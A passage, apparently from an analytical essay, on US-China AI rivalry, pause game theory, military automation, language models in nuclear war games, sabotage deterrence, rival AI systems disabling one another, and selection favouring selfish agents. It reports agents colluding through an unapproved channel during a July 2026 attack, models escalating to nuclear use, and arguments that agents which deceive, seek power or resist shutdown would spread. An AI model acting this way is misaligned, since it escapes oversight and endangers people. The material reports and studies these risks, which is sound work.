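A law could hold every American developer to the same pace, but no legislature can bind both the United States and China. Each government decides for itself how fast to develop AI, and each has to consider war as well as profit.

### How protection can look like a threat

When a country moves troops to its border because it fears an invasion, its neighbour cannot tell that the move is defensive. The neighbour sends troops too, and the first country concludes that it was right to worry. Both are now closer to a war that neither wanted. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

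AI makes a rival's intentions even harder to read, because the same chips and models have both commercial and military uses. A data centre used to design medicines one month can be used to plan air strikes the next. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to fix will also find flaws in an enemy's software. Counting a rival's chips therefore reveals much less about what it is preparing for than counting its missiles does.

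American chip policy shows how the dilemma can work. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The same measure looked hostile in Beijing, where the foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent also said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they may still buy because they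 were trying to build their own. If so, a policy meant to protect the American lead also gives China a stronger reason to build a chip industry that Washington can't restrict.

### When a state would choose to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine whether a state could want a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work) for purely selfish reasons. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A pause is a temporary halt to make the technology safe, after which one of the states still builds it. A state that paused keeps control of the superintelligence it builds, but one that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, which would be a catastrophe for both states.

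Four variables determine what each state prefers. The capability gap, Δ, is the stronger state's lead in areas such as computing power and research. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured on the same scale and can be larger than 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. When σ is small, the stronger state almost always wins.

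If both states make the same choice, the stronger one wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when they are equally capable. A state that races while its rival pauses effectively adds 0.15 to its capability. With σ = 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the two were otherwise equal. The table shows the expected payoffs for two equally capable states when W = 1.

| One state's expected payoff | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
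|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| This state pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C = 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer a joint pause. Critics of a moratorium have this prisoner's dilemma in mind. When C = 3, each state does best by copying its rival, so a moratorium can last if each trusts the other to keep it. When C = 10, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races, because the added danger from its own racing outweighs the value of its chance of winning.

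More generally, let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state will join a pause that its rival is keeping if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))q − 1

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)q − 1

The next table applies these formulas to several cases. Unless a row gives another value, W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Lowest C at which a state pauses | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
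|---|---|---|
| Level states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level states, smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Level states, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| State with a lead of 0.2 | Any | 1.4 |
| State 0.2 behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Self-interest therefore favours a moratorium when states fear a loss of control, expect the loser to do fairly well, and can't be sure they would win a race. A gap between the states has mixed effects. With a gap of 0.2 and a C of 3, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

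The model may make pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that a pause removes all the danger, however little safety research achieves in the meantime. Each state also chooses only once, so the model leaves out how either would discover that the other was cheating.

Policy depends on how large a value governments assign to C. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe it is large, and they cite public letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and a declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The polls show that many people are worried, but governments haven't consistently acted as if they shared the worry. President Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after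 taking office in 2025.

### Is there really a race?

The American government says that there is an AI race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race" and makes global dominance in AI its main goal. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's claims that "speed wins" in military AI and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth's remark comes close to an official statement that the United States should accept less safety in return for speed.

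Chinese leaders describe their aims differently. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Xi gave up little by saying this, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing down the one ahead. Chinese companies are also investing heavily. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

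The law professors Arbel and Tokson think "race" is the wrong word for competition over military AI because, unlike the contest to put a person on the Moon, it has no finish line. New weapons have always spread to other countries that could build them, so a state could secure a permanent victory only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. They think officials who want such a victory should say so openly.

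Arbel and Tokson also argue that the leader's discoveries help everyone else. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked, but it showed that a model could become much better by reasoning at length before answering. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies did this with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, but these depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy.

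Talk of a race can also create one. Each side sees the other's investment as aggressive and invests more in response, and developers get an excuse to do less safety work.

This is a good argument against expecting a permanent victory, but speed can still be an advantage without one. A temporary lead could decide a war that began during it, and a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to hurry even if the belief is wrong. The point about leaks may be more useful to supporters of a slowdown. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the United States could delay for longer than the size of its lead suggests before China caught up.

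### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, and China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

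In a November speech, Bessent said that the AI dialogue between the United States and China had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries expected to share good methods for testing advanced models before release. The channel would let each side warn the other quickly about serious incidents. Such a warning could matter a great deal if an AI system escaped its owner's control and attacked a foreign network, because the victim might otherwise mistake the attack for a deliberate act of war. But these plans do not limit how fast either country develops AI.

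The Shenzhen meeting took place three days after the new American chip rule. Both governments called it constructive, but *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) reports that they announced no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

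Bessent's account leaves the scope of this agreement unclear. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The second version would allow a drone to choose and attack a single vehicle. Neither version includes a way for one government to check that the other is complying. This may be harder than counting missile silos, because whether a weapon waits for human approval may depend on a setting in its software.

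### How speed removes people from decisions

Suppose an officer has to approve every shot at an incoming drone and needs ten seconds to check each target. The officer can approve six shots a minute. If the enemy sends 60 drones a minute, at least 54 get through, while a system that fires on its own might stop most of them. The army could add officers, but the enemy can probably add drones more cheaply. So the army lets the system fire unless an officer objects. As attacks get faster, the time to object shrinks, until the officer is still formally in charge but has no time to step in.

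Two rival armies may each prefer that people approve every shot, but requiring approval becomes a handicap once the other side stops waiting for it. People can lose control of these decisions without either army wanting that or any system malfunctioning, because the machines do the job well.

People's slower reactions are a handicap, but they also give people time to notice mistakes. If one country's system misidentifies a flock of birds as an attack and fires, the other country's system detects real missiles and fires back. When people are in charge, somebody may have a few minutes to question the first report or call the other side. Two automatic systems could exchange several rounds of fire before anybody understood what had happened.

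Arbel and Tokson report that both Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. They also report that Hegseth ordered the American armed forces to build AI into various military systems.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use these weapons. Israel and North Korea have not. But language models are entering defence work, where they may influence which options a leader sees. A president with ten minutes to choose from options an AI system prepared has less control than these statements suggest.

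A developer can try to limit how an army uses its models. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a personal newsletter, gives a timeline of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which ran into 2026, though it is a weak source for details of the negotiations. It reports that Anthropic agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile and cyber defence, but the Pentagon wanted "all lawful use" without any categorical limits. As with safety work, one developer's refusal achieves little if a competitor takes the contract instead. A law against the uses a developer refuses to allow would be more reliable, because "all lawful use" would then exclude them.

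### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If armies rely on AI systems for advice, it matters how those systems behave in a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, had AI models lead two invented nuclear powers against each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

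In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which would strike the enemy's homeland. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions.

When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, mostly because they took advantage of its restraint. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six out of eight. A model that seems peaceful in one test may therefore escalate in another. However, the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, which could explain part of the change.

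The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. A model playing to win therefore had good reason to escalate and would lose ground by making a concession. Real leaders who used a nuclear weapon would risk losing their allies, their cities and their own lives. The lack of concessions may reflect this scoring more than how a model would advise a president.

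All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out war. The rule applied to 5% to 15% of nuclear-level actions and always made them more extreme. The ironically titled forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the resulting headlines. Accidents do happen in real crises, but Payne chose how often they happened in the games, so the results can't show how likely an accidental war is.

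Other researchers have found less escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. Their first game ended without a war, although the players staged nuclear demonstrations.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a much larger set of simpler questions. They asked eight American and Chinese models to choose from fixed lists of options in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

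These figures are closer to Payne's than they look. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the format, because the questions Jensen and colleagues used had no opponent to beat or territory to win. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's study, while the slightly newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study.

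The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions about escalation. For 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others. Nuclear options made up 31% of the advice to North Korea and 10% of the advice to the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy between the countries. But a model whose advice on nuclear threats changes when the question is repeated is a poor adviser, even if its average answer is moderate.

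Neither study included human players, so it's hard to say whether the models are more or less warlike than people would be under the same rules. Both also tested the models without human supervisors, who could reject bad advice or accept it if short of time.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state that can't trust its rival to slow down could threaten to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will not let a rival gain lasting dominance through superintelligence if they can prevent it. They could hack the rival's data centres to ruin its training runs, or bomb the data centres if hacking failed. Since every state knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

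The formulas of Roussel and colleagues show why such a threat could help. If sabotage cancelled half the speed a state gains by racing, two evenly matched states would keep a joint pause whenever C was above about 0.8, instead of 1.6. If it cancelled all the gain, racing would bring only danger, and neither state would want to break a pause. Successful deterrence would also keep the world multipolar, because nobody could get far enough ahead to dominate. But it would not limit competition among the AI systems that states and companies had already deployed.

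It is much less certain whether the threat would work. A state has to know when its rival has gone too far, and an attempt to build superintelligence may look like ordinary commercial research until late. Some breakthroughs come from better methods, as with o1, and don't require a conspicuous new data centre. A state that expects sabotage can spread its computers over many sites, put them underground or hide them. A state that thinks its rival is close to success may have to choose between attacking on weak evidence and waiting too long.

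Sabotage also only delays a project, because the researchers keep their knowledge and the state can rebuild. Arbel and Tokson point out that permanently ending a competitor's AI research would take widespread destruction and continual monitoring.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate, so neither side has to act while peace lasts, whereas sabotage requires attacking first. A country that lost its largest data centres might lose its banking, hospital and military systems along with its AI project, and could respond with force. Arbel and Tokson warn that a state which feared subjugation might strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the same fear to keep states from racing. That fear is more likely to restrain them if they agree in advance on what would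 count as a bid for dominance and let others check that they aren't making one, but governments that could agree on this much might also be able to agree on a pause.

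## Whether many AI systems would stay level

Unless states or companies sabotage one another, a multipolar world lasts only if nobody pulls decisively ahead. A leader might pull ahead by using its AI to speed up its research, keeping its methods and weights secret, or controlling most of the chips and electricity. It might also disable its rivals before they could protect themselves.

### When a leader could shut out its rivals

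The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine that last possibility in an essay on the "polarity problem". They imagine AI systems that make plans, seek power and act on their own, and in which an attack permanently disables any rival that hasn't finished its defences. The result depends on how long the first system needs to plan and carry out an attack (A), how long the second needs to prepare a defence (D), and how far the second lags behind the first (L).

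Count the days from when the first system is ready to act. It can attack on day A. The second system is ready on day L and safe on day L + D. One system therefore ends up alone if

A < L + D

For example, if the second system is 15 days behind the first and a defence takes 3 days, the second system is safe on day 18, before the first can finish preparing an attack that takes 30 days. If the second system is 60 days behind and an attack takes 6 days, the first system wins long before the second is ready. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add a few days' uncertainty to these numbers, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second.

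The time a system takes to become capable of an attack or a defence cancels out of the formula because it is the same for both systems in the model. This is surprising, since many arguments for a single winner start from a sudden leap in ability. A leap could still matter if it made attacks much quicker to prepare.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect conditions to favour the first system. In hacking, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender hasn't fixed. If each side has the resources to find only one flaw, the attacker will probably find one that the defender has missed. Defence does better when both sides use more resources, because the defender can eventually find nearly all the flaws. Developers could therefore help several systems survive by fixing weaknesses in advance.

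Scarce computing power could help too. Suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare and a defence takes 50, but work on the defence starts 51 days after work on the attack. The attack comes one day before the defence is complete. If scarcity makes both jobs take 50% longer and the lag stays the same, the attack comes on day 150, but the defence is complete on day 126.

A leader that could attack might still choose not to. Suppose it values victory at 1 and peace at 0.6. If a failed attack would leave it with 0.5, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 20%. If its rivals would retaliate and leave it with nothing, the chance has to be above 60%. A leader with a 90% chance against each of five rivals has only a 59% chance of beating them all, if the attacks succeed or fail independently. But rivals that run the same software might all be defeated through the same flaw,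 so variety among systems protects them. Uncertainty can also help, because a system that doesn't know whether it is in the lead has to consider that another will strike while it prepares to attack.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, argues that even a major breakthrough takes time to turn into power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded only in July 1945, and the United States did not gain control of the world as a result. Rivals also have an easier task than the leader, since they need only enough strength to resist. This is a fair reply to the claim that a single winner is certain. But the United States never tried to use its monopoly to conquer other countries, and Wu accepts that the doubts and internal disagreements that restrain human organisations might not restrain an AI system.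 AI could also shorten the years of engineering between a discovery and a weapon.

### How close the leading developers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into one index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the top place. The median leader held it for about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

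However, developers often overtake their own models. A later table from Epoch AI lists the company behind each leading model, and the lead moved to a different company in only nine of the 17 changes up to June 2026. OpenAI held the lead for about 80% of the time between the first and last of these changes, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind ever displaced it. Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, although the uncertainty in each score was several points. In this record, three American companies are therefore close together, with OpenAI usually ahead.

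Other developers are further behind. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up how long ago a proprietary model had first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the best American one was Amazon's Ergo. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry made a similar comparison for hacking and related skills.

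| Models that are behind | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight model for cyber skills, 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

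The four-month figure is probably too low. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once it is no longer significantly worse than an earlier leader. If it has to score higher than that leader, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public ones.

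Comparisons of released models can also miss a lead that a developer has in unreleased ones. While Anthropic was holding back its Mythos-class models, for example, an outsider who looked only at public models would have underestimated how far ahead it was.

The 93-day figure may not mean that open models are catching up, because it uses a different index and the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the Chinese lag could grow to about nine months because of tighter American chip rules and new defences against training on American models' answers. The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has too few chips. The nine-month figure is a trade-press estimate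 of what might happen, so it is weaker evidence than the measured lags.

Arbel and Tokson argue that followers stay close partly by copying. If so, they would find it harder to keep up with a leader that used its best model only for its own research. Wu adds that an organisation run by AI might leak less than one run by people, because its parts would have no private interests tempting them to sell secrets.

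### Why the same lead could matter more

A lead of a few months is a bigger advantage when progress is faster. Epoch AI estimates that leading models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At those rates, a four-month lead grew from less than 3 points to about 5.

The effect would be much larger if AI took over most AI research. Suppose the follower reaches every level of capability exactly three months after the leader.

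| Time in which capability doubles | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| Half a month | 64 times |

The follower hasn't slowed down in any of these cases, and the lag in months never changes. But at the fastest rate, the leader has gone through six doublings that the follower has yet to make. (Capability here means something that can be multiplied, such as the amount of research a developer's systems complete in a day. A benchmark score can't be read this way.)

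Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how much faster research gets when the AI doing it improves. If twice the capability makes research twice as fast, each doubling takes as long as the last, and the leader's advantage stays the same. If research becomes more than twice as fast, the doublings get shorter and the leader pulls away. If it becomes less than twice as fast, perhaps because the easy discoveries run out, the doublings get longer and a three-month lead matters less over time. Wu relies on this last possibility to argue that a leader may hit a bottleneck while others catch up.

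There is some evidence that AI already speeds up its own development. In the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which contributors added very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This covers only one project, and developers could finish bigger pieces of software without making discoveries faster. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving is more relevant, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI.

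None of this shows that the leader benefits more than its rivals, which have similar tools. If the leader did benefit more, one developer should stay ahead for longer and longer. That had not happened by June 2026, when Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI, even though progress had been faster for about two years. It could still happen later if research comes to depend less on people, since research that needs them at several steps can't speed up very much.

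Once AI systems do most of the research, computing power determines how many of them can work at once. A developer with five times as many chips can run about five times as many copies of the same model. Stolen or published weights would let a small rival run equally capable AI researchers, but far fewer of them. Wu thinks physical limits will slow a leader down, and calculates that the 2016 version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, used more than 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 for a human player. But a shortage of electricity or chips also slows the followers, and it favours whoever already has the most.

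### What counts as one competitor

A thousand companies competing for customers could all run on copies of three AI models. If copies of the same model acted together whenever it mattered, there would be only three powers, even though there would appear to be a thousand rivals. Wu's definition of competition among AI systems therefore requires the systems to have different goals as well as to be separate.

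The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence that copies of an AI system can work together without their owner's permission. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills at the time. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack and exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

But the agents had all been given the same kind of test, so they gave up nothing by helping one another. The incident doesn't show that an agent working for one bank would betray it to help a copy working for another. About 500 agents also stayed out of the attack, so sharing a model didn't make them all behave alike.

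Different instructions can make copies of the same model behave differently. In the simulated races by Pham and colleagues, a short description of an executive changed how a model played. Copies with different owners might therefore really compete. The danger of a bloc is greatest if the copies share a goal that their owners didn't give them, because that goal would outweigh their instructions.

Copies can also fail together without communicating. If a model misreads a certain kind of market signal, every firm that uses it may sell at the same moment. Even with many firms, the economy would be about as exposed to a single mistake as if one firm made all the decisions.

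### Whether several powers are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several AI powers to one. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. In a large population of systems, about a tenth would be friendly and could speak up for people. People might also gain influence by joining alliances of the kind Bales described, as small states do. When two AI powers are evenly matched, even modest human help could decide which of them wins.

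Wu also concludes that several systems would probably be safer. The reasoning resembles the usual argument against tyranny, because a lone ruler would lack the outside corrections that Bostrom described. Several powers can also make a first strike less attractive, since an attacker that defeats one still has to face the rest.

Whether many AI systems are safer for people than one depends on what a single system can do. Suppose there are ten independent systems. If one friendly system is enough to protect people, and each has a 10% chance of being friendly, people have a 65% chance of safety, compared with 10% under a single ruling system. But if one hostile system is enough to destroy people, all ten have to be friendly. Even if each were 95% likely to be friendly, people would have only a 60% chance of safety, compared with 95% under a single ruling system. Having many systems is therefore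 safer when defence is easy and alignment is unreliable, and more dangerous when attack is easy and alignment is fairly good.

The ten systems also have to be independent. If they are copies of two models, the 65% chance falls to 19%. Developers that use similar training methods could make the same mistakes, which would have much the same effect even if their models were different.

A balance of power could also be unstable. A leading power that expects a rival to overtake it may attack first, whereas a secure single power has no rival to fear. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main worry is a long war that nobody wins, in which humanity becomes a "civilian casualty". A system might survive such a war on well-defended computers while its attacks ruined the farms and power stations that people need. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think their model of attack and defence is a poor guide to conflicts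 between AI systems and people, so a stable balance among the systems wouldn't show that people were safe.

They therefore don't recommend simply adding more developers, because every additional project makes it harder for humanity to decide against building power-seeking systems, or to find and disable them in time. They have more confidence in making sure attackers lose a lot if their attacks fail and in fixing security flaws early, which would also make it harder for an AI system to overpower people.

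Their comparison is about systems that seek power for themselves, and they treat fighting as the main danger of having several. Obedient systems could avoid fighting while the companies that own them kept replacing people to compete with one another. A single secure power would not face that pressure to compete, but nobody could stop it from neglecting people for its own reasons.

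## Selection among competing AI systems

Competition also changes what AI systems are like. Companies copy the systems that earn money and switch off the ones that don't. If this goes on long enough, the typical system may behave quite differently from the ones people first designed.

### Three conditions for evolution

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and some kinds must leave more copies than others (unequal copying). These conditions don't require genes or living things. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three.

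AI systems can vary even when they start from the same model. Two law firms can give it different instructions, training data and limits, and programmers can fork an open-weight model by copying it and developing the copy separately. Systems inherit traits when a developer retrains last year's model or a company reuses instructions that worked. Hendrycks thinks even models trained from scratch inherit something, because developers reuse successful designs, data and training methods.

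Unequal copying happens whenever a company buys more of the assistant that closed the most sales and cancels the other one. A successful design can even spread through a rival's product. After Internet Explorer lost its users, Microsoft moved to a new browser, Edge, which is now based on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

Small advantages compound quickly. Suppose 1% of a company's AI sales agents exaggerate, and each time the company replaces its agents, it copies the exaggerators 10% more often than the rest. The ratio of exaggerators to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, so exaggerators make up half of the agents after about 48 rounds. If the company replaces its agents every week, that takes less than a year, while 48 human generations take more than a thousand years.

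### Why selection might favour selfish systems

Selection can happen if the three conditions are met, but the conditions do not establish which traits it will favour. Hendrycks expects it to favour selfish traits, and his argument has two premises.

One premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Companies hand tasks to AI because it is cheaper. People check the results at first, but they stop after months without having to correct anything. The company then gives the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse fall behind. Once AI systems develop their own successors, the original developers' intentions matter less and less.

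The other premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others. This doesn't require selfish intent. Lions that kill a rival's cubs have more offspring, whether or not they intend to. Similarly, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will generally earn more. Agents that deceive people, gain power or make themselves hard to switch off would have similar advantages.

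If both premises hold, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers might build altruistic systems, but selfish systems would outcompete them. Hendrycks calls his scenario speculative and accepts that unprecedented worldwide coordination could prevent it.

Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AI as selfish. Selection could plausibly favour selfishness in this sense, but that doesn't mean the winning systems would have, in his words, "no motivation to cooperate with humans", since an obedient system, such as a spreadsheet that replaces a bookkeeper, can also put people out of work.

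The advantage of breaking rules also depends on enforcement. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns a company 10 and the authorities have a 20% chance of catching it. If the fine is above 50, the shortcut loses money on average, so an agent that breaks the law only when doing so is profitable would obey. Selection therefore favours whatever behaviour the environment rewards, and experiments can show how this affects the rest of a system's behaviour.

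### A market in which agents go bankrupt

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether selection can change AI agents that know nothing about it. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

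Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, each wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent ran out of money, the researchers replaced it with a new one. To make the new agent's prompt, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation".

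To break even, an agent needed to get 80% of its answers right in the first market, or write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. At the start, the average agent got 37% right and wrote about 310 tokens, so it lost money in both.

Rewriting might change prompts in a particular direction even without selection, so the researchers also ran a control version without money. In each round of the control, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each version ten times.

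| | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Market that fines wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Market that charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, agents became brief and almost always wrong. Their prompts came to include lines like "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Agents that wrote more tokens were usually more accurate (correlation 0.82), probably because they worked through the problem step by step. Charging for tokens therefore made agents less accurate, although nobody had rewarded wrong answers. In eight of the ten runs, all the agents at the end descended from one original agent.

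Accuracy also rose under random replacement. With only ten runs, the rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone tends to make prompts more thorough. Perhaps half of the improvement in the market that fined wrong answers came from this, although that market still ended significantly above the control (p = 0.041). The collapse in the other market is stronger evidence of selection because it went in the opposite direction and left accuracy 57 percentage points below the control (p = 0.005).

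Pilgrim and colleagues rule out scheming, in which an AI system secretly plans to achieve its own goals. Neither the agents nor the copy of Claude that rewrote the prompts was told how the market paid agents or that they could go bankrupt. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and couldn't communicate with one another. The population changed because some agents lasted longer and left more descendants, not because any agent changed its behaviour to survive.

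The market was unrealistic because it paid for answers that were almost always wrong. A customer who checked the answers would leave, so the researchers expect this problem mainly in work that people can't or don't check. They also tested only one model on one kind of task, after adjusting some of the settings in a pilot. But the mechanism could affect safety as well as arithmetic. An agent that asks a person before taking a risky step uses more time and tokens than one that goes ahead. A market that rewards cheap agents could select against those that ask, though the experiment didn't test this.

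### Models trained to win over an audience

The underlying model stayed the same in the simulated market. Developers can also build competition into training, which changes the model itself. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social-media posts about news stories.

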